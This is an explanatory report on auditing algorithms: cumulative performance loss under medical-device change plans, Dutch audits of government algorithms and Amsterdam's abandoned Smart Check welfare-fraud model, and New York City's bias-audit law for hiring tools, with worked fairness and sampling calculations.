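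The starting dates for the EU's high-risk duties have kept changing. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act so that the duties would start no later than December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### Ten small steps

Suppose the plan for the intensive-care alarm had compared each new version only with the one before it. The manufacturer releases ten updates. Each reduces false alarms and lowers sensitivity by 0.9 points, and each test is large enough to rule out a loss of 2 points:

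| Version | Sensitivity | Loss since previous version | Loss since original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 89.1% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Update 2 | 88.2% | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Update 3 | 87.3% | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Update 10 | 81.0% | 0.9 points | 9.0 points |

Every update passes. Yet among 1,000 emergencies the original would miss 100 and the tenth update would miss 190.

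The remedy is to measure each update against the version that the FDA assessed. With the same 2-point margin, update 3 fails, and update 2 probably fails too, because the test would have to be extremely precise to show that the true loss is below 2 points when the measured loss is 1.8. The FDA's alarm example uses the original device as its reference, and the 2024 edition recommends testing against both the original and the latest version.

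Fibresolve shows why the wording matters. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the 10-point comparison as one with the "previous iteration", which for version 2 was also the original. If each later version is compared only with the one before it, performance could decline over successive updates. The device would still have to meet the original's fixed endpoints, but the study's threshold for sensitivity was just 30 percent, so sensitivity could fall well below 44.6 percent.

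Afdideh and colleagues designed AEGIS, a system for managing updates to medical AI, to compare each update with a fixed reference, and tested it on a sepsis model. The original model had a sensitivity of 0.723, and the minimum allowed was 0.66. A retrained version scored 0.702, which met the minimum, but AEGIS sent it for clinical review because it was more than 0.015 below the original. The researchers had arranged the data to trigger each type of decision, so the test checks the system's logic but isn't evidence about real hospitals. Even that check gave a mixed result, because AEGIS approved the next version with a lower sensitivity of 0.697. An auditor would want to know which rules allow approval of an update that falls short of the fixed reference.

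A fixed reference also misses losses in one group of patients that barely change the overall figure. If older patients account for 15 percent of emergencies and the alarm's sensitivity for them falls by 10 points, overall sensitivity falls by only 1.5 points. The ten updates might also include different kinds of changes, such as new sensors, new inputs and retraining for one group of patients. The impact assessment is supposed to cover their combined effect, but the manufacturer writes it before making any of them. The IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, therefore calls for continuing to monitor cumulative changes and confirming that the evidence still supports the device's intended use and risk profile.

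A stricter plan would set one limit on the total performance a device could lose through updates, measured from the assessed version and never reset. The limit would apply to each important group of patients as well as to the average. To measure the loss, the manufacturer would run both the assessed version and the new one on recent cases that the developers had not seen. Once the device reached the limit, the next update would need a full review.

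American law already sets a fixed reference for competitors. Many makers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan, so a competitor can't qualify by matching a device that has gradually become worse. But once the FDA clears the changed version in a later submission, that version can become the new reference. The agency does not intend to re-review the earlier changes during that submission, though it wants to understand the device's current performance. If the reviewer doesn't also compare the device with the original, the FDA could accept a version that has gradually become worse as the new reference.

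### The manufacturers' case for flexibility

Manufacturers can fairly argue that freezing a model is also unsafe. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead companies in Europe to sell devices with static models, which can't adapt to drift. Change plans help only with changes that a company can foresee, and foreseeing them is often hard for the most innovative devices. Preparing a plan can also delay a device's launch, so the IMDRF suggests that a company worried about delay could submit its plan with the first change instead.

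The US Chamber of Commerce makes a broader version of the argument about generative AI devices, on which the FDA (2026) asked for comments in August. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. This is a business federation's prediction, not a measurement, but the IMDRF also expects change plans to bring improvements to patients sooner and spare regulators repeated reviews.

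Ten updates might also change a device greatly by making it much better. A limit on total change would block those improvements, so the limit should apply only to losses in performance. Some losses are worth accepting, because nurses who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to the real ones. A hospital might gladly give up 3 points of sensitivity to halve the number of false alarms. The manufacturer can make that argument to the FDA in a new submission, with evidence about how nurses respond. A plan that compares each version only with the last would never require the manufacturer to make it.

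## Dutch public auditors and Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

The Netherlands Court of Audit audits the Dutch central government. It is more independent than a medical device maker testing its own updates or a bank's internal auditors, because the ministries neither choose it nor pay it. *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit* (Irrgang, 2021) describes its yearly audit of each minister's spending, operations and policy results. The Court sends its recommendations to ministers and Parliament but cannot switch a system off.

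### Nine government algorithms

When the Netherlands Court of Audit began to look at algorithms, national auditors had few guidelines for judging whether a government used them responsibly and lawfully, according to the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*. The Court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced a framework for this. The framework, which the Court tried out on three algorithms, covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT management, and ethics.

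The Court ties each audit question to a risk. According to an English extract published by the EUROSAI IT Working Group, a network of European public auditors, the likelihood and size of harm depend on the technique, the data and the effect on citizens. A simple lookup of addresses therefore needs less scrutiny than a model that helps decide who gets a benefit.

The Netherlands Court of Audit consulted many government organisations about the framework before using it for a larger audit. This gave them a say in the criteria and meant they couldn't later object that they had never seen them. For the larger audit, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the auditors chose nine algorithms through a risk analysis. Some were simple, such as one that helps send traffic fines to the right address. Others made part of a decision automatically, such as awarding housing benefit.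 The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of Parliament, that the allowances system containing the housing benefit rules calculates €15.8 billion a year for 5.7 million households.

Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that the problems with the other six ranged from poor control over performance or effects to bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. Algorithms used by the police, the migration directorate and the identity data agency failed on several points. In its full report, the Court made recommendations about agreements with outside suppliers, IT management, bias, and the supervision of bodies that operate at a distance from ministries.

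The Court picked the nine algorithms by risk, so six out of nine is not an estimate of how many Dutch government algorithms are faulty. An algorithm also missed the standard if it failed any basic requirement, so a badly managed password counted the same as a biased model.

The state secretary for digitalisation used the findings to improve the government's rules, according to Computable. Two years later the Court looked at AI across central government. It found 433 systems in use or already tested, and the organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Only 5 percent were in the official algorithm register. This audit shows that publishing a framework had not led most organisations to do the basic paperwork, but it had a broader scope than the 2022 audit and doesn't show whether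 the six failing algorithms improved.

In its 2022 audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit also warned that withdrawing an algorithm can have drawbacks. It pointed out that after the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Amsterdam faced the same trade-off a year later.

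### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

The best account of Amsterdam's model comes from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their main story, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), is also available from the Pulitzer Center.

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or make an unannounced home visit, and the investigation may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find wrongdoing in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million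 a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

The city's data scientists used 3,400 past investigations to train an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that is fairly easy to inspect. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

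The city took more precautions than most. According to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, it used the Court of Audit's framework and assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. A flag could not lead directly to a refusal. One employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, adds that staff worked through a checklist of six questions so that they would not simply trust the score. The application form disclosed the algorithm and let people opt out, but nobody did.

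The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission (whose vice-chair is the legal scholar Çapkurt) and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. They did so while the city was still building the model, so none of them had evidence of how it would treat applicants in live use.

### The objections of the Participation Council

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed Smart Check. City staff first presented the project to the council in late 2021. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

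The council had three main objections, according to the project history on Openresearch.amsterdam. It said that treating a person's year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that the city was processing a lot of personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens without enough transparency or democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 percent and called the model disproportionate.

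The city removed age and some other variables, which dealt with the first objection, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to have agreed. He may be right, but the objection about proportionality was calmly argued, and removing variables didn't answer it. The elected city council could have decided the question, but officials didn't inform its members until March 2023, the month they planned to start the pilot.

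### Four answers to whether the model was fair

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model by citizenship. Here "worthy" means that an application really did need investigating, which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud:

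| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged applicants, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who were not worthy of investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

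The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, since a flag against one of them was more likely to be wrong. An auditor who looked only at statistical parity, which underlies the impact ratios in New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, would have missed the disadvantage to Dutch applicants.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share as its measure because officials wanted the harm from needless investigations to fall equally on each group. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent more often than Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often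 than women.

The choice is defensible, but it means that people who did nothing to justify a flag can face different risks even when both groups have the same rate of wrong flags. Going by the percentages in the table, about 47 percent of the Dutch applications and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones were worthy of investigation. Suppose the city had adjusted the model until it wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group. Those errors would all fall on the remaining 53 percent of Dutch applicants and 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants. Their chance of being wrongly flagged would be about 28 percent if they were Dutch (15 ÷ 53) and 37 percent if they were not (15 ÷ 40).

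No adjustment can equalise both the false positive share and the false positive rate if the groups have different proportions of worthy applications and the model wrongly flags any of them. But a more accurate model makes fewer wrong flags in every group and can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

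The law doesn't settle the choice either. According to TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far the quantitative methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

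### How reweighting worked

The team knew that the project would end if it couldn't correct the bias, so it changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 1,000 people with a non-Western nationality, of whom 600 were labelled worthy of investigation, and 1,000 with a Western nationality, of whom 450 were. In a common form of reweighting, each worthy case counts as 0.875 of a case in the first group (525 ÷ 600) and 1.17 in the second (525 ÷ 450). Cases that were not worthy are weighted up in the first group and down in the second. Both groups now have a weighted total of 525 worthy cases, so the model gains less from using characteristics that merely tend to go with nationality.

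On the historical data, the retrained model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western nationalities, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

But the team had corrected only for nationality. The gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents, whom the first version had already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, did even worse under the new one. This came out only when Lighthouse checked the results for parents, which the city had not done. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model that is fair to migrants on average may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

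### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran Smart Check on 1,582 live applications and it flagged 408 (26 percent). The biases had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. Lighthouse found that investigations increased, while the chance of finding an application worth investigating barely changed from the manual process. But Çapkurt, citing the city's final evaluation, writes that the algorithm selected such applications more effectively than caseworkers did, and Openresearch.amsterdam reports fewer false positives. Lighthouse notes that the model had fully replaced manual screening, so the city couldn't compare its results with caseworkers' decisions on the same applications (although the Pulitzer Center's version describes a human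 review alongside the model). A comparison with an earlier period can't separate the effect of the new method from that of a change in the applicants. Neither side's claim is therefore very secure, but the rise in investigations clearly failed to meet one of the city's own goals.

Lighthouse's evidence also has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its new figures differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse discloses all this and says it saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. The arrangement is still useful for outside auditors, who could strengthen it by watching the tests run.

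### Why the correction did not hold

The model flagged too many people partly because its training data had a much higher share of cases worth investigating than the population it screened. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, because they came from people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. In the manual process, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of all beneficiaries. Similarly, the sepsis alert was less often right in hospitals with less sepsis. Lighthouse concludes that the threshold for flagging people was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

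This shift explains the extra investigations but probably not the reversal of the bias. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged 28 percent of the Dutch applicants who were not worthy of investigation and 37 percent of the non-Dutch ones. If those rates stayed the same while the share of applications worthy of investigation fell to 10 percent in both groups, the model would wrongly flag about 25 percent of all Dutch applicants and 34 percent of all non-Dutch ones. The pilot showed the opposite pattern, so something else must have changed, such as the mix of people within each group or how staff judged the flags. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so a "wrong" flag in the pilot may not mean exactly what it meant in the historical data.

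Chance is the other possible explanation. If half of the 1,582 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 110 men and 134 women, it wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. The difference would be 3.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.6 points. Even if the model treated men and women identically, a gap at least this large would appear in about one pilot in ten. Lighthouse made eight comparisons, by gender, citizenship, parenthood and several age limits, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance. Comparisons that involve a small group are even less certain.

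These counts are invented, and the same 22 percent would be stronger evidence if there were more wrong flags. But they fit the city's own conclusion that its bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' phrase "bias reemerged" reasonably describes the measured gaps, but it is less certain as a claim about how the model would have treated the next 10,000 applicants.

The choice of fairness measure explains why the reweighted model looked ready for a pilot. It can't explain the reversal, because the city and Lighthouse both used the false positive share before and after it. If the city had also required a limit on the gap in false discovery rates, the model might have failed before it was used on real applicants.

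### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended it. He said afterwards that it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Groot Wassink's formal reason was that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can do that, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable. Amsterdam's court of audit, which is separate from the national one, had just raised the same point in a review of the city's rules for managing algorithms. It found that the rules adequately addressed 49 of 61 relevant risks, and it urged the city's executive to discuss with the council how much certainty about bias they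 should and could aim for. The executive agreed in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), dated October 10, and promised proposals for the first half of 2024, but the city dropped Smart Check before the debate took place.

With an agreed limit, the city could have calculated how big a pilot it needed. Using the invented counts above, it would have needed about 4,400 applications for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size between men and women. That is nearly three times the size of the pilot, or about a year's applications. De Koning's team had asked for another 12 months. The city could have collected the data without affecting anyone by storing the scores and hiding them from staff, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model. It would also have had to review a random sample of the applications that the model didn't flag.

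The local auditors examined three algorithms, not including Smart Check, and disagreed with the city's claim that none of them involved profiling. According to Çapkurt, the auditors suspected that officials and suppliers avoided the word because it sounded bad. Profiling triggers extra safeguards under privacy law, and a system's owner can escape them by calling the profiling something else.

### Did the checks work?

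Amsterdam's checks arguably worked. The city decided in advance what to measure, tried the model on a limited number of people with human review of each flag, and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam never tested whether its welfare model singled out vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency told Lighthouse that it had never audited its own model for bias. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Amsterdam's failure cost half a million euros, which is small by comparison. Someone in Amsterdam was also willing to act on a worrying result when the project's own staff wanted to continue, which was not the case at OpenAI in April 2025.

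De Zwart draws the opposite lesson. He says the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Amnesty International argues in *Automating Suspicion* (2026) that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations in policing, social security and migration. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that audits algorithms for ministries, would allow profiling welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, says whether to stop altogether is a difficult question. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she says it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination completely, partly because people can only really establish it afterwards.

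The pilot is weak evidence for a general ban, because it tested only one model, with a badly chosen threshold and a few hundred flags, and another model might do better. But the Participation Council's case didn't depend on the bias test. If 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, about 47 of the 1,582 in the pilot were. Even if Smart Check caught all 47, the other 361 people it flagged, nearly nine in ten, were not committing fraud. Some of them had made mistakes, and correcting a mistake early can save a family from debt. Whether that justifies screening everyone is a political question that even a perfectly unbiased model would not settle. The checks worked as a test of the model, but the city had no step at which the council's objection could have stopped the project before it reached live applicants.

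National rules have since become more specific. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority set five conditions under which public bodies may use risk profiling without a special law, and the government adopted them in December. A public body must:

- investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and deal with it;
- check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway;
- have a person make a meaningful judgement before the profile has consequences;
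- make sure that the selection has no other significant effects automatically;
- tell people about the profiling.

Çapkurt thinks the authority misread European privacy law and overlooked the right to private life, which may require a specific legal basis. The conditions are still useful as audit criteria, though they set no numerical threshold for unacceptable discrimination.

Stopping the model also left the flagging to caseworkers, in whose decisions the city had measured bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this the hard part of the decision to stop. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said her group had always considered the manual process discriminatory too. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the journalists published their story. The city could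 audit this bias every year with the method it used before the pilot, when it compared caseworkers' wrong flags by group.

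## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City prescribes a measure of fairness for employers, whereas Amsterdam chose its own for its welfare model. Under Local Law 144, passed in 2021, employers and employment agencies may not use certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, and was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

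### Which tools count

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) fills in the details of the law, which the department enforces. A covered tool uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation. It must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which it does only if the employer:

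- relies on its output and nothing else;
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

The audit requirement covers early screening as well as the final decision. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), excludes software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied for a specific job.

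Two companies can rent the same tool for scoring résumés, yet only one may need an audit. If the first gives the score 40 percent of the weight, and a written test and years of experience 30 percent each, it needs an audit because the score counts more than any other factor. If the second gives all three equal weight, it doesn't need one, although someone who applied to both would get the same score. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't see the weights.

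For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists in the second half of 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. There is a case for exempting a tool that hardly affects anyone's chances, but an inspector can't identify one by examining the software, because a tool's influence depends on how recruiters behave.

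### What the auditor does

An auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, and Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement over who counts as a legitimate one. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer is legally responsible for making sure the tool is audited. The vendor often holds the data the auditor needs, and the law doesn't require the vendor to hand it over. The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors.

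The rule prescribes the calculation. For a tool that selects people, the auditor works out each group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who move forward) and divides it by the rate of the most selected group:

> Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor calculates a ratio for each of two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of these, so a full audit has 23 ratios.

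The data should normally come from real use of the tool. An auditor may pool data from several employers, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on the pooled audit only if it contributed its own data. If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data. It forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex from other information.

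Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary includes the audit date, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, rate and ratio. It also includes the number of people whose race or sex was unknown. The employer must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Those candidates can ask for a different selection process, but Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to provide one.

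Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer whose audit produces a ratio of 0.3 meets the audit requirement by posting the result, and the law lets it keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law, but a published ratio of 0.3 would be useful to anyone suing the employer.

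### How two people can change the result

Suppose a tool screens 340 applicants from two groups:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 300 | 60 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Smaller group | 40 | 6 | 15% | 0.75 |
| Smaller group, with two more selected | 40 | 8 | 20% | 1.00 |

The difference between equality and a result that might interest a federal investigator is two people, which could easily be due to chance. If the tool gave everyone the same 20 percent chance, it would still select six or fewer of the 40 people in the smaller group about 29 percent of the time. Chance can also make a biased tool look fair. If the smaller group's true chance were 15 percent and the larger group's rate stayed at 20 percent, the tool would select seven or more of the 40 about 39 percent of the time, which would put the ratio above 0.8.

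If each group had ten times as many applicants and the rates stayed the same, the ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. A reader therefore needs the number of applicants as well as the ratio.

The city's own worked examples have the same problem. In one, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, compared with two of the four women. This difference of one person gives the men a ratio of 1.00 and the women a ratio of 0.67.

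Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, even though the reliability of a ratio depends on the number of people in the group. In the city's example, a group of four is 2.4 percent of the 168 people, so the auditor can't exclude it. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, which is easily large enough for a useful ratio.

An employer could get a larger sample by going further back in time, but then the result might describe an older version of the tool. In the example above, if the 340 people were a year's applicants, a sample ten times as large would cover a decade. Even a one-year sample can become outdated. If an auditor examines all of 2025's decisions in January 2026, the employer can rely on that audit until January 2027, when the oldest decisions will be two years old. The rule doesn't require a new audit if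 the vendor retrains the model in the meantime.

### Other employers' data, and invented data

Pooling data from several employers produces a large sample quickly, but it can hide bias. For example, a tool might select 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men for warehouse jobs, and 50 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men for office jobs. The impact ratio is 0.6 for women in warehouse jobs and for men in office jobs. Pooling the data raises the ratio to 1.0, because the tool selected 80 of 200 people from each group overall. The city allows employers to pool their data even if they are hiring for different types of jobs.

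Real data show a similar effect. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that used tools from the vendor pymetrics. Overall, the tools recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But in 10.6 percent of individual positions, the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and statistically significant. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to these positions.

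The researchers accounted for the low ratios that testing hundreds of positions will produce by chance, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. About 60 percent of applicants didn't report it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The applications also came from many countries and predate enforcement of the New York law. The study is still strong evidence that a pooled audit can miss what happens in individual jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position.

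For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, which employers and vendors had published in 44 reports. Sixteen percent of the reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will usually look fair if there are enough of them, but they contain no information about the tool.

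Missing information was a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and a few audits had far more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go under the deliberately extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. Seventy percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28 percent when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

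The reports also lacked version numbers or similar details, which made it hard to tell whether a tool had changed between audits. Some 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports they replaced. An employer can therefore renew its audit every year without the auditor looking at any recent decisions.

### The search for published audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. They checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

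The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with job openings in New York City, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

An employer with no audit on its website may not have broken the law. It may not use an automated hiring tool, or its tool may fall outside the law's definition. An employer with no notice online may have emailed it to applicants, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for any jobs. Other employers may have broken the law, for example because they had never heard of it or because they commissioned an audit and then hid it. The public can't tell which explanation applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 18 audits don't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers needed one.

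Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. So the law has changed at least one employer's behaviour, though applicants benefit only if the company's recruiters are fairer than the software. New York doesn't require employers to test their recruiters for bias, whereas Amsterdam tested its caseworkers as well as its model.

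Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these audits were below 0.8, while 53 percent of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are closer than they look, because a full audit has 23 ratios. If low ratios occurred at random at a rate of nine in 386, about 42 percent of full audits would contain at least one. A low ratio for a group of a dozen people may be due to chance, so the 53 percent does not mean that half the tools discriminate.

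The published audits may also be more favorable than the unpublished ones. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors have a commercial reason to make audits sound necessary, but a company might withhold a poor result because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and taken it down before the study began. The employer didn't reply when the researchers asked about it, and may have stopped using the tool.

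### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's hotline, and 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even a working hotline would probably reveal few violations, because the city asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who never received a notice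 is unlikely to know either.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. All 32 came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. Employers that had not published an audit could not be in the sample, so the review is of little use for estimating how many employers ignore the law.

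The city replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because the city had barely looked for violations. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits, and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits, so they have an interest in telling employers to expect stricter enforcement.

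The promised improvements would mostly help with employers that have drawn a complaint or already published an audit. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the bias audit law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still has a note that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

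Connecticut's law draws on New York's but does not require audits. From October 2027, employers will have to tell applicants and workers about such tools, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). In discrimination cases, courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias. This gives Connecticut employers a reason to test their tools, whereas in New York an honest audit can become evidence against the employer. But the public may never see the results of the Connecticut tests.

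### What one number leaves out

The prescribed calculation keeps audit costs low, because an auditor can do it from a table of counts without seeing the vendor's code, and it should let readers compare employers. In practice, auditors don't all calculate the ratio the same way. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54 percent of audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Some auditors had used a different comparison group. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

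The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. With a large enough sample, a tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would score close to 1.0, an excellent audit result, even though it would waste the employer's money and reject good applicants by chance.

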